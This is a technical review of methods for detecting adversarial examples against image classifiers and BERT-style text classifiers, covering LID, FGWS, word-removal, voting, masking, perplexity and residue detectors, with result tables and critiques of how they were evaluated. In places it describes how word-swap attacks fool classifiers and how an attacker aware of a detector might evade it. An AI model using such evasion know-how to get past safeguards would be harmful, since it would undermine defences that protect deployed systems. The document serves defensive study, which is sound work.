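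Another possible explanation for the CIFAR-10 results is that a high LID in the softmax layer partly reflects low softmax confidence. LID distinguished adversarial images best in that layer, whose outputs are the class probabilities, and poorly in the convolutional layers. If the network assigns most clean images a high probability for one class, its outputs for them form a tight cluster for each class. An image whose probability is split evenly between cat and dog then lies midway between two clusters, at nearly the same distance from every member of both, so its LID is high by the formula above.

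Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested how detection changes with the confidence of the attack. In the C&W attack, this is set by κ, the margin by which the wrong class's score must exceed all others. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of the LID detector was 99.1% at κ = 0, 93.9% at κ = 10 and about 83% from κ = 20 upwards. The share of attacks it detected fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 40% at κ = 40, even though they trained a new detector on the same attack at each setting. Training on all the settings together did not fix this, since it lowered the AUC at κ = 0 to 84.2%.

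Lu and colleagues also tested images that an attacker had made to fool a different network. On MNIST, C&W images made this way with κ = 40 fooled the target network about 95% of the time, and the detector flagged only 36% of them.

Low confidence therefore seems to explain only part of LID's success on images. An AUC of 83% is well above chance, and LID also detected BIM-B, which continues far past the decision boundary. EAD, the other attack that Lu and colleagues tried, does not fully fit this explanation either, because one version of it was easier to detect at κ = 10 than at κ = 0.

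### Adapting LID to BERT

Liu and colleagues applied the same formula to the first-position vector output by each of BERT's 12 layers, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting 12 numbers. BERT starts every text with the same marker, so all the distances would be zero for the first-position vector that enters the first layer. The first layer's output is the earliest vector at that position that contains information about the rest of the text.

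Liu and colleagues also built a simpler detector, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE). Unlike LID, it directly measures how close a text is to its nearest training example with the same predicted label. It does this with embeddings from four models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART) and gives the four distances to a logistic regression.

Liu and colleagues attacked BERT in three ways. The character attack misspelt randomly chosen words. The word attack used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates sets of synonym swaps over several generations. The phrase attack translated texts into other languages and back. For each attack, they paired the successful adversarial texts with the originals, trained the detectors on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest.

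The table gives accuracies, and guessing would score 50%. DISP and FGWS are existing text detectors. DISP repairs suspicious words and FGWS replaces rare ones, as the next section explains.

| Detector | IMDB, character | IMDB, word | IMDB, phrase | MultiNLI, character | MultiNLI, word | MultiNLI, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 91.4% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 73.3% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| MDRE, BERT only | 89.4% | 75.4% | 91.3% | 61.0% | 59.0% | 63.8% |
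| MDRE, four models | 91.9% | 75.6% | 95.1% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| DISP | 89.4% | 77.1% | – | 75.0% | 61.4% | – |
| FGWS | – | 79.6% | – | – | 61.3% | – |

LID's accuracy averages 88.8% on IMDB and only 64.4% on MultiNLI, or about 77% over the six tests. Liu and colleagues contrast the overall average with accuracies near or above 90% on images, and conclude that adversarial text is hard to detect. But the IMDB average is close to the image results, and if text itself were the obstacle, accuracy should have been low on both datasets.

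Liu and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is harder because its test pairs come from different sources than its training pairs, which makes even clean pairs look unfamiliar. The shorter texts may also matter. In one of their examples, the attack changed a single word, "declined" to "dipped", and LID missed it. In another, BERT's confidence on the original pair was 90%, so the attack had to change many words, producing "further alter can support me improvement even more", and only LID caught it. But LID also caught a pair with just one changed word, so these examples are only suggestive.

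### Testing the claim of success

Liu and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for LID and MDRE together, except on MultiNLI character attacks. LID itself also trailed both DISP and FGWS by almost 3 points on MultiNLI word attacks. The held-out set for that test had about 1,300 examples, which gives each accuracy a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. The order is therefore uncertain, but LID clearly had no lead.

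The comparison may even have favoured LID, which learned from thousands of examples of the attack used in the test, whereas DISP received credit for an adversarial text only if its repair restored BERT's original label. MultiNLI has three classes, so a repair could change one wrong label to another. That change would show that something was wrong with the text, but it would still count as a failure.

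The results also don't show how well LID would detect an unfamiliar attack. Ma and colleagues trained on one image attack and tested on others, but the text experiments used a detector trained separately for each attack. Someone defending a real system would not know which attack to expect. RDE, the density detector from the previous section, needed no attacked texts.

The size of the changes is another concern, especially for the character attack. That attack could make up to 256 edits to an IMDB review, about one for every word of an average review. The MultiNLI limit was 128 edits, nearly four for every word of an average pair. Liu and colleagues do not report how many edits the attacks used, but their example misspells about half the words in a sentence. Weerasinghe and colleagues' bounds suggest that damage on this scale could raise LID by itself. Misspelling reviews at random, without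 changing the prediction, would show whether the detector flags those as well. Ma and colleagues ran a control like this on images, but the text experiments used only clean texts as negatives. The 91.4% accuracy may therefore come mainly from recognising badly misspelt reviews.

Other models' predictions suggest that the three attacks differed in how badly they damaged the texts. Liu and colleagues trained a second BERT with a different random seed and gave it the adversarial texts that had fooled the first. These are the shares of adversarial IMDB reviews that the second BERT and two of the other models classified correctly:

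| Model | Character | Word | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second BERT | 36.6% | 70.0% | 18.3% |
| RoBERTa | 86.1% | 87.1% | 32.2% |
| BART | 82.9% | 84.3% | 30.1% |

Most of the phrase attacks fooled every model, although each model classified at least 92% of clean reviews correctly. Translation back and forth may have changed the meaning of some attacked reviews, in which case those reviews were not adversarial examples.

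The word attacks were much more specific to the first BERT, so many of those reviews probably lay close to its decision boundary. Yet word attacks were the hardest for LID to detect on both datasets. They should have been the easiest if LID mainly reflected low confidence on text, so the result fits the idea that LID responds to damage. The two BERTs also disagreed on 70% of the word-attacked reviews, so disagreement within an ensemble of identically built models may be a more useful signal on text than the image results suggested.

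Liu and colleagues did not test softmax confidence or a density score such as RDE, so the closest comparison is with the version of MDRE that uses only BERT. LID was more accurate in three of the six tests and less accurate in the other three. Its largest leads were 12 points on MultiNLI character attacks and 9 points on IMDB word attacks. But LID used 12 numbers and this version of MDRE used only one, so LID's gains may come from combining several layers rather than from measuring growth.

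### Whether the original reason applies to text

Ma and colleagues' argument relies on an attacker who can change every coordinate of the input, which a text attacker cannot do. It might still apply deeper in the network, where changing one word can alter all 768 coordinates of the first-position vector. The idea that an adversarial input's neighbours come from several classes could also hold there.

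In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) found a difference between images and text that may be relevant. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the data at each layer and divided it by the layer's width. This ratio fell with depth in BERT and RoBERTa but rose in image classifiers. They also approximated each layer's data surface by the directions in which the data varied most, and measured how much of an adversarial example lay outside it. Adversarial examples were closer to the surface in the early layers of BERT and RoBERTa than in the later layers, and the reverse was true in image classifiers.

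This suggests that several of the 12 LID values for a text may contain little useful information. But this does not easily explain why LID did better on images, because the useful layers in Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network were also the late ones. Altinisik and colleagues measured the dimension of a whole layer's data, which may behave differently from the dimension around a single input.

### Repeated texts and the choice of k

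Text collections often contain reposts, templates and standard phrases, and the LID estimate is very sensitive to them. If a text has an exact copy among its neighbours, the smallest distance is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the estimate drops to zero. A near-copy has a milder effect. For example, if the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, changing the smallest to 0.001 lowers the estimate from 1.7 to 0.43.

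Several copies can have the opposite effect. If all k neighbours are copies of one another, they are all at the same distance, so every logarithm is zero and the estimate is infinite.

These cases can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Changing one word in a duplicated review moves it away from its copies and raises its LID from zero, whether or not the change fools the classifier. The original of an adversarial text is also a near-copy, so it should not be among the reference texts.

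Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, ran into a related problem when they estimated LID for each word in a prompt, using the prompt's other words as neighbours. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles. The average was around 10 for most of their datasets, but the standard deviation exceeded 100 for one and 200 for another. Removing the common words and punctuation brought it down to at most 2.26, yet harmful and harmless prompts still overlapped too much to separate. (LID did separate them when Yung and colleagues used one vector per prompt, a result that belongs with the discussion of large language models.)

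A larger k makes the estimate more precise but less local. If the data fit the model behind the formula, the relative error is roughly 1/√k, or about 22% for k = 20 and 3% for k = 1,000. But a text's 1,000 nearest neighbours may include distant texts from several topics or classes. Liu and colleagues tried 18 values of k, the even numbers from 10 to 40 plus 100 and 1,000.

Averaging also hides where the growth occurs, because the formula gives the same weight to near and far neighbours. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) describes a variant called multiLID, which keeps the logarithm for each neighbour separate. With ten neighbours and eight layers, the detector gets 80 numbers instead of 8. With 20 neighbours and BERT's 12 layers, it would get 240, and it would need enough attacked texts to learn how to use them.

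*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the embedding model, and that different estimators are not directly comparable. An LID threshold chosen for one version of BERT may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the texts and the attack stay the same.

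## Detectors that change words and watch the prediction

An image detector can test a prediction by adding random noise to the picture and classifying it again. In 2019, Kevin Roth and colleagues built a detector based on how the noise shifts the class scores. A word cannot be changed by a small amount of noise, so text researchers replace, mask or delete words instead. The resulting detectors measure neighbourhood uncertainty, as ADDMU's random masking does. They scored well between 2020 and 2023, but the papers that introduced them left softmax confidence out of their main comparisons.

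### Replacing rare words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues noticed that attacks tend to swap common words for rarer ones (*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, 2020). When they attacked RoBERTa on IMDB reviews with the synonym attack PWWS, the replaced words typically occurred about 990 times in the training data and their substitutes about 80 times.

A control attack that picked words and synonyms at random lowered word frequency even more, so the drop does not mean that attackers look for rare words. Because most words in a text are common, almost any synonym is likely to be rarer than the word it replaces.

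Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), tries to reverse the swap:

1. Mark every word whose log frequency in the classifier's training data is below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among a set of word embeddings.
3. Insert the most frequent candidate, provided it is more frequent than the marked word.
4. Classify both versions, and flag the text if the probability of the originally predicted class falls by more than a second threshold, γ.

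In one example, RoBERTa gave "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" a 99.9% probability of being positive. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed the prediction to negative at 56.3%. FGWS then replaced both new words and happened to restore the originals, which returned the prediction to 99.9% positive. The probability of "negative" had dropped by 0.562, so FGWS would flag the text at any threshold γ below that.

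The example is weaker evidence than it appears. Calling a comedy "smelly" is unlikely to be praise, so the correct label may have changed. The attack also cut softmax confidence from 99.9% to 56.3%, so the simplest baseline would have detected it.

On IMDB reviews, FGWS caught 76.4% of PWWS attacks and 81.5% of attacks by a genetic algorithm, at a false positive rate of 9.3%. The older detector DISP, which uses one BERT-based model to find suspicious words and another to reconstruct them from context, caught 66.2% and 70.4% of the same attacks. On the short sentences of SST-2, FGWS caught only 65.6% of PWWS attacks and 57.0% of genetic attacks. Its best F1, 91.4%, came against a simple baseline attack that Mozes and colleagues had also used to choose δ.

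They also report results at stricter thresholds, which is unusual for work on text detectors. At a false positive rate of about 1%, FGWS still caught at least a third of the attacks on IMDB reviews. If one input in 100 were an attack, about a quarter of FGWS's alarms would be real, compared with 6% for ADDMU in the earlier example.

Yin and colleagues later tested FGWS against TextFooler on SST-2. At a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught 62.9% of the attacks and softmax confidence caught 64.0%, but FGWS had an AUC of only 76.5%, compared with 88.0% for softmax confidence. A detector that caught 62.9% at that threshold and ranked the remaining texts at random would have an AUC of about 76.4%. FGWS probably ranks those texts so poorly because many contain no word for it to replace, so they all get a score of zero.

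### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, remove every word in turn, putting an "unknown word" token in its place. For each removal they compute the word-level differential reaction (WDR):

WDR(xᵢ) = f_y(x without xᵢ) − max f_c(x without xᵢ), over all other classes c

Here f is the classifier's raw score for a class, and y is the class it predicted for the full text. A negative value means that removing the word changes the prediction.

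One of their examples is a review that calls a film "absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and a "sick joke". The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive.

| Word removed | Original review | Attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" or "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" or "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
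| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The margin of 4.02 corresponds to a softmax confidence of 98%, so a detector based on confidence might well miss this text. But removing either of the swapped words reverses the prediction, whereas removing "worst" from the original review does not.

The detector sorts the values for all the words and passes the list to a set of decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 clean IMDB reviews and 1,500 that PWWS had attacked. On held-out reviews it caught 95.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10.5%. Its F1 averaged 92.1% over 30 splits of the data, compared with 89.5% for FGWS.

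The WDR detector also worked on attacks it had not been trained on. Its F1 was 94.2% against TextFooler and 88.0% against BAE, where FGWS scored 65.6%. Over 28 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, WDR beat FGWS in 22, and all five of its losses were against PWWS. FGWS has an advantage against that attack because it looks for synonyms in the same dictionary that PWWS uses.

These results do not isolate the effect of removing words. Removing most words from a long review barely changes the margin, so most values in the list are close to the margin for the full text. With two classes, that margin determines softmax confidence, so the decision trees could learn to flag low confidence. A fairer test would give them only the change in margin.

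The detector did worse on short reviews. On sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, it caught 82.2% of BAE attacks, but its F1 of 68.5% implies that it also flagged about half of the clean texts. Mosca and colleagues suggest that the prediction for a short clean text may depend on one or two words, as it does for an attacked text.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, condense similar measurements into one number. They delete each word, record the fall sᵢ in the probability of the predicted class, and compute

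H = −Σᵢ |sᵢ| log |sᵢ|

They call this an entropy, although the values |sᵢ| need not add up to 1. A word contributes most when deleting it lowers the probability by about 0.37, and almost nothing when the drop is close to 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, the four deletions in the table give an H of 0.65 for the attacked review and 0.11 for the original. "Absolutely" contributes 0.36 of the 0.65, and "tough" only 0.04. The score therefore responds mainly to instability spread over many words. It should raise fewer false alarms on short texts with one decisive word, but it could miss an attack that depends on a single swap.

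On Amazon and Yelp reviews, the detector's AUC was between 95.4% and 97.5% against three attacks on BERT, while FGWS scored between 70.3% and 88.9%. On tweets labelled for abuse, the detector's AUC ranged from 83.5% to 93.0%. Shen and colleagues suspect that the attacks often replaced the abusive words with harmless ones. If so, some of the texts the detector missed were not adversarial examples.

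### Voting over many versions

In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) change many words at once. They suspected that the swaps in a word-level attack depend on one another, so disturbing the combination would undo the attack's effect. To check, they masked 40% of the words in news stories at random. The classifier still labelled over 90% of the clean stories correctly and recovered the right label for about half of the adversarial ones.

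The RS&V detector makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% or 80% of the words in each with random synonyms, leaving the most frequent words unchanged. It adds up the classifier's scores for each class over the copies and flags the text as adversarial if the class with the highest total differs from the original prediction.

RS&V was tested on three datasets, three classifiers and five attacks, starting from 1,000 texts per dataset. For BERT, its average F1 was 92.1% on AG News, 96.5% on IMDB and 93.0% on questions from Yahoo! Answers. FGWS scored 4 to 5 points lower on each. RS&V compares only labels, so in this form it has no adjustable threshold and therefore no AUC to compare with those of the density detectors.

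In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use a language model to choose the replacements. Their detector (MLMD) masks one word at a time and fills the gap with each of RoBERTa's three most probable words in turn. A 20-word sentence yields 60 versions, and if the classifier gives 45 of them the same label as the original sentence, the score is 45/60 = 0.75. A low score indicates an attack. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, and choosing it this way requires attacked texts.

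They tested 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, with 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts in each. These are the accuracies for TextFooler attacks on BERT:

| Detector | AG News | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 87.8% | 88.0% | 76.9% |
| WDR | 97.0% | 94.8% | 79.0% |
| MLMD | 98.3% | 94.6% | 90.1% |

MLMD's clearest gain is on the short sentences of SST-2, possibly because replacing a word with a plausible alternative damages a short clean text less than blanking it out. The tests do not distinguish this from other explanations.

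The method is slow on long texts, since an average IMDB review of 215 words needs 645 runs of the classifier. A follow-up, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025), uses gradients to find words that matter little to the prediction and skips them. It reports that this greatly reduces computation with no loss of detection performance.

### Perplexity

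Perplexity depends on the average log probability that a language model gives to each word of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | earlier words))

If the model gives every word in a ten-word sentence a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Replacing one word with one that is 1,000 times less likely doubles it to 100, if the other probabilities stay the same. In a 200-word review, the same swap would raise it only to about 52.

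This calculation does not use the classifier, so a text gets the same perplexity whether or not it fools the classifier. Perplexity therefore cannot measure the classifier's uncertainty. It tests only the first part of the argument about missing training data, that an attacked text looks unusual, and awkward writing that nobody has attacked looks unusual too.

Yin and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. In detecting TextFooler attacks, perplexity had an AUC of 72.4% on SST-2, 78.0% on SNLI, 79.3% on Yelp and 91.1% on AG News. Attacked texts tend to be less natural, but the signal is weak on three of the four datasets. Attackers can weaken it further by checking how well each substitute fits the surrounding words, as the genetic attack in the FGWS tests already did with GPT-2.

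### Uncertainty in another form

Detectors that delete, mask or randomly replace words measure neighbourhood uncertainty, but not model uncertainty. FGWS is a borderline case because it tries only one altered text, chosen by a rule about word frequency. Perplexity is a real alternative to uncertainty because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless explain their detector with the manifold argument. They say that masking pushes a text off the surface of normal language and the language model's guesses bring it back, which changes the prediction only if the text was adversarial. To test the language model's contribution, they classified the masked texts without filling the gaps. The detector's accuracy, averaged over four classifiers and four attacks on AG News, fell from 95.9% to 92.9%. They take this as support for their account, but it suggests that the return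 to normal language is mostly unnecessary, since most of the accuracy remained when they used only masked texts, which they describe as further from normal language.

RS&V is even harder to reconcile with the manifold argument. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a technology story as world news with 54.2% confidence. The randomly altered copies were worse English than the attacked text, and one included the phrase "a security flaw that blue users at risk". Yet a vote across them restored the correct label with 93.6% confidence. If distance from normal language had caused the error, making the text stranger should not have corrected it.

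A better explanation is that the attack finds a small region of wrong predictions surrounded by correct ones, so most changes to the text make the prediction correct again. Such a region need not be far from the training data. Zhang and colleagues similarly explain that TextFooler is easy to detect because its texts lie close to the decision boundary, where masking easily undoes the attack. It remains unclear how much these detectors add to softmax confidence.

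### What each detector requires of the attack

The detectors depend on different properties of the attack and require widely different amounts of computation. The table shows the number of classifier runs for each detector on a 43-word news story, the average length in Zhang and colleagues' AG News data.

| Detector | Classifier runs | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 2 | The inserted words are rare and have more common synonyms |
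| WDR | 44 | The prediction depends heavily on a few inserted words |
| RS&V | 26 | Random synonyms break up the attacker's combination |
| MLMD | 130 | Refilling a single word often restores the old label |
| Perplexity | 0 | The inserted words read unnaturally |

An attacker who knows the condition can try to violate it. Mosca and colleagues expect future attacks that do not rely on a few influential words. Spreading the effect over many word swaps might also defeat MLMD, which refills one word at a time. RS&V would still change most of the swapped words at once.

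Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on AG News, letting the attacks query a convolutional network together with its detector. With FGWS, the combined system gave the right label after an attack 76% to 80% of the time when the attacks ignored the detector, and 43% to 51% when they took it into account. The second range is not far above the undefended network's 35% to 44%. Mozes and colleagues had found that attacks became much weaker when they could use only equally frequent synonyms. But an attacker trying to evade FGWS only has to avoid words that FGWS would replace, which is a looser restriction.

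RS&V lost little accuracy, staying between 81% and 89%. Wang and colleagues think its randomness misleads the attack's search, because the same text can get a different answer each time. An attacker could reduce that randomness by submitting each text several times and averaging the answers, though this would take more queries. The result therefore shows that RS&V resists these five attacks, but not that it would resist every attacker who knows how it works.

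## A direct comparison of discrete and continuous inputs

Researchers who move a detector from images to text usually change the input, the classifier and the attack together, so a lower score has several possible causes. In 2022, Raina and Gales tried to isolate the effect of the input by attacking text as though it were continuous and images as though they were discrete. They concluded that the nature of the input strongly influences which detectors succeed. Their tests show that image detectors lost to a new, specially trained detector on most text tasks, but they provide much weaker evidence that discreteness was the cause.

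### Predictions in both directions

The discreteness of text could weaken an uncertainty signal because it rules out arbitrarily small changes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that people rarely notice small pixel changes, so an image attacker can preserve the correct label by keeping the change small. According to the argument about missing training data, such a change also moves the image off the surface of natural photographs. A synonym swap, however, produces a new sentence that may be just as ordinary as the original, in which case there is no particular reason to expect the model to be uncertain about it.

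Rare words are another possible cause. Attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, and a model has few examples to learn a rare word's embedding from. *FRAGE* (2018) found that rare words, unlike common ones, usually do not have neighbours with related meanings. In one set of embeddings, the nearest neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic". Distances from such an embedding are a poor guide to meaning. But the same paper found that rare and common words lie in different regions of the space. This ought to help a density detector, because a text full of rare words would lie in an unusual region.

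Nearest-neighbour scores and LID also work best if the space around an input is smooth. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether this holds for the token embeddings of GPT-2 and three language models with about seven billion parameters. They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. As with LID, the growth of this count gives the dimension. On a smooth, gently curved surface, a plot of the count's logarithm against log r is a straight line, so a significant bend is evidence against such a surface. All four models had tokens that failed the test, and most of these were word fragments or tokens that occur only at the start of a word.

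This result concerns single tokens, whereas the detectors in earlier sections mostly use one vector for the whole text, taken from a later layer. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities can carry through to a model's output under certain conditions, but they do not test any attack detectors.

The opposite prediction is at least as plausible, because a word swap that moves the input a long way should be easier to notice than faint pixel noise. Raina and Gales use this argument to explain why their detector works. They expect large changes to the input to leave large traces in later layers. On their account, discreteness makes attacks harder to catch with detectors designed for images but easier to catch with theirs. Both can be true only if the traces appear somewhere that the image detectors don't check.

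Discrete inputs also restrict the attacker. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) notes that early attempts to attack language models struggled to optimise over discrete text, but calls this difficulty "only a temporary roadblock".

### The residue detector

The new detector uses the first-position vector from the last layer, which the classifier's final step turns into class scores. Raina and Gales argue that a well-trained network puts nearly everything this step needs into the first few principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. An attack has to shift the vector along those directions to change the prediction. Because the attacked text is unusual, it probably also shifts the vector along directions that the final step ignores. The network removes nearly all variation in the last components, so this unintended shift,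 which Raina and Gales call the residue, should appear mainly in the middle ones.

To detect it, they use a linear classifier:

P(adversarial | x) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the vector for text x, w is a list of 768 weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. These 769 parameters were trained on the task's training texts and an attacked version of each.

The detector receives the whole vector, so Raina and Gales ran a further experiment to find out which part it uses. They kept only five consecutive principal components at a time, then measured the text classifier's accuracy and retrained the detector. The classifier did best with the first components, while the detector did best with roughly the fifth to the tenth. These are "central" only in a loose sense, since there are 768 components.

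A linear detector can succeed only if the attack pushes most texts in the same direction, so a large residue would not be enough. For example, if clean texts have values between −1 and 1 along some direction and attacked texts have values near −3 or 3, no single cut-off separates the two groups.

### Results on five tasks

Four of the five tasks involve classifying text: film reviews (IMDB), tweets labelled with one of six emotions, news stories (AG News) and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia). Raina and Gales attacked these with PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms, and fixed the number of swaps. In the fifth task, a model grades transcribed answers from a spoken English test on a scale of 0 to 6. The attack on this task appended the same three words to every answer to raise the grade.

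The table gives the best F1 of each detector. FGWS is the word-frequency detector from the previous section.

| Task | Attack | Effect | Residue | FGWS | Mahalanobis | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25 swaps | Fools 70% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Tweets | 6 swaps | Fools 77% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| News stories | 40 swaps | Fools 65% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
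| Encyclopedia entries | 25 swaps | Fools 52% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Spoken English test | 3 added words | Grade +0.51 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The residue detector beats Mahalanobis distance on all five tasks and uncertainty on four of them. Its F1 ranges from 0.80 to 0.99, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.75 to 0.90 for uncertainty.

An F1 of 0.75 is better than it may look next to the 0.67 that flagging every text would score. If the scores of clean and attacked texts form two bell curves of equal width, a best F1 of 0.75 corresponds to an AUC of about 81%, 0.78 to 85%, 0.84 to 92% and 0.90 to 96%. By this rough conversion, the image detectors distinguish attacked texts from clean ones fairly well on all five tasks.

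For each result in the uncertainty column, Raina and Gales report the best of six measures, including mutual information, two kinds of entropy and plain softmax confidence, so the column doesn't isolate model uncertainty. Picking the best measure each time also makes detection look slightly better than it would with any measure chosen in advance.

Uncertainty-based detection clearly outperformed the alternative on the encyclopedia entries, which are just as discrete as the other texts, so discreteness alone does not make the signal fail. A likely reason for the result is that the classifier correctly labeled 99.2% of clean entries, compared with 93% to 95% of examples in the other three classification tasks. An uncertainty detector raises few false alarms when the classifier is rarely uncertain about clean texts.

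The residue detector's 0.99 on the spoken English test is less impressive than it seems, because every attacked answer in training and testing ended with the same three words, and the detector only had to recognise them. The uncertainty figure for this task is also hard to interpret, because the listed measures are normally computed from class probabilities, but this model outputs a grade.

Another problem is that the attack on news stories allowed 40 word swaps, although AG News stories average about 43 words in other researchers' data. A story with most of its words replaced may have lost its meaning, and a detector could probably catch it without a subtle signal.

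It is also unclear how many of the attacked texts were adversarial examples. The attack fooled the classifier on only about half of the encyclopedia entries, and Raina and Gales don't say whether they removed the failed attacks before testing. If they kept them, much of the residue detector's score may have come from recognising edited text, whether or not the edits changed the prediction.

### How far a word swap moves the input

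To measure the effect of discreteness, Raina and Gales also attacked the embeddings directly. They used projected gradient descent, which, like BIM, repeats small gradient steps, and allowed each number in an embedding to change by at most 0.1. A real attacker could not do this because they have to use actual words.

They then compared the two attacks by the average l₂ norm of the change to the input embeddings, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in them. On tweets, the average norm was 50.2 for word swaps and 5.35 for the continuous attack. The largest change to any single number averaged 3.26 for word swaps and 0.08 for the continuous attack.

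They also measured the residue that each attack left in the last layer. For each principal component, they took the average absolute value over clean texts and over attacked texts, then divided the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation among clean texts. The residue score is the average of these ratios over the components.

| Task | l₂ norm, words | l₂ norm, continuous | Residue score, words | Residue score, continuous |
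|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 73.5 | 6.73 | 0.181 | 0.111 |
| Tweets | 50.2 | 5.35 | 1.201 | 0.676 |
| News stories | 67.9 | 5.41 | 0.642 | 0.393 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 57.4 | 6.57 | 1.355 | 0.991 |
| Spoken English test | 94.6 | 8.22 | 0.201 | 0.135 |

Word attacks moved the input about 9 to 13 times as far as continuous attacks. This confirms that realistic text attacks take large steps, at least compared with this continuous attack. The gap may be partly an artefact of how the texts were aligned, which the paper does not explain. If a synonym splits into more tokens than the word it replaces, every later token shifts, and a position-by-position comparison would count them all as changed.

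The residue scores rose much less, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. They also don't explain where the detector succeeds. Among word attacks, encyclopedia entries have the highest residue score but the lowest F1 (0.80), while film reviews have the lowest residue score but an F1 of 0.91. The continuous attack on tweets left slightly more residue than the word attack on news stories (0.676 against 0.642), yet the detector's F1 was 0.67 on the tweets, no better than flagging everything, and 0.95 on the news stories.

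One possible reason is that the residue score uses absolute values. If an attack changes a component from 1 to −1, the score stays the same, but a linear classifier can detect the change. The detector may therefore depend on a consistent direction of change that the residue score doesn't measure.

### Text and images, each discrete and continuous

The main test of the discreteness hypothesis compares discrete and continuous inputs for both text and images. The text classifier is the one for tweets, attacked through its words (discrete) or its embeddings (continuous). The image classifier is a VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For the discrete version, Raina and Gales reduced each pixel value to one of four brightness levels and trained a second VGG-16 on the reduced images. They then adapted the synonym attack to images by treating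 the nearest permitted level as a pixel value's "synonym".

The table orders the attacks on each kind of input by the size of the change. Of these sizes, Raina and Gales measured only 5.35 and 50.2. The rest are rough estimates. They assume that the change made by the continuous text attack grows in proportion to its limit, that each swapped pixel value moves by one level (85 on a scale of 255), and that the continuous image attack changes all 3,072 values in a picture by its full limit.

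| Input and attack | Size (l₂) | Residue | Uncertainty | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, continuous, limit 0.1 | 5.35 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Text, continuous, limit 0.3 | about 16 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Text, 3 word swaps | 35 to 50 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Text, 6 word swaps | 50.2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Images, continuous, limit 12 | up to 665 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Images, 200 values swapped | about 1,200 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
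| Images, 400 values swapped | about 1,700 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Images, continuous, limit 48 | up to 2,660 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Detection by uncertainty reaches an F1 of 0.74 to 0.78 on ordinary text and 0.70 to 0.81 on ordinary images. The text scores fall within the image range, so they give no sign that detection collapses on text. Attack strength matters more than the type of input. On images, raising the perturbation limit from 12 to 48 adds 0.11 to the F1 of uncertainty and 0.15 to that of Mahalanobis distance.

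The comparison within text depends on what we hold equal. The continuous attack with a limit of 0.1 fooled the classifier on 73% of tweets, and the six-swap attack fooled it on 77%. At these similar success rates, uncertainty detected the word swaps better than the continuous attack (0.78 against 0.71), as did Mahalanobis distance (0.77 against 0.70). The discreteness hypothesis predicts the opposite.

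The hypothesis looks better if we compare the attacks by size instead. With a limit of 0.3, the continuous attack moved tweets perhaps a third as far as six word swaps did, but both image detectors caught it more easily. Word swaps therefore seem harder for them to detect at a given distance. This may be because a gradient attack moves the input mostly in directions that change the prediction, whereas much of the change from a synonym swap may have nothing to do with the prediction.

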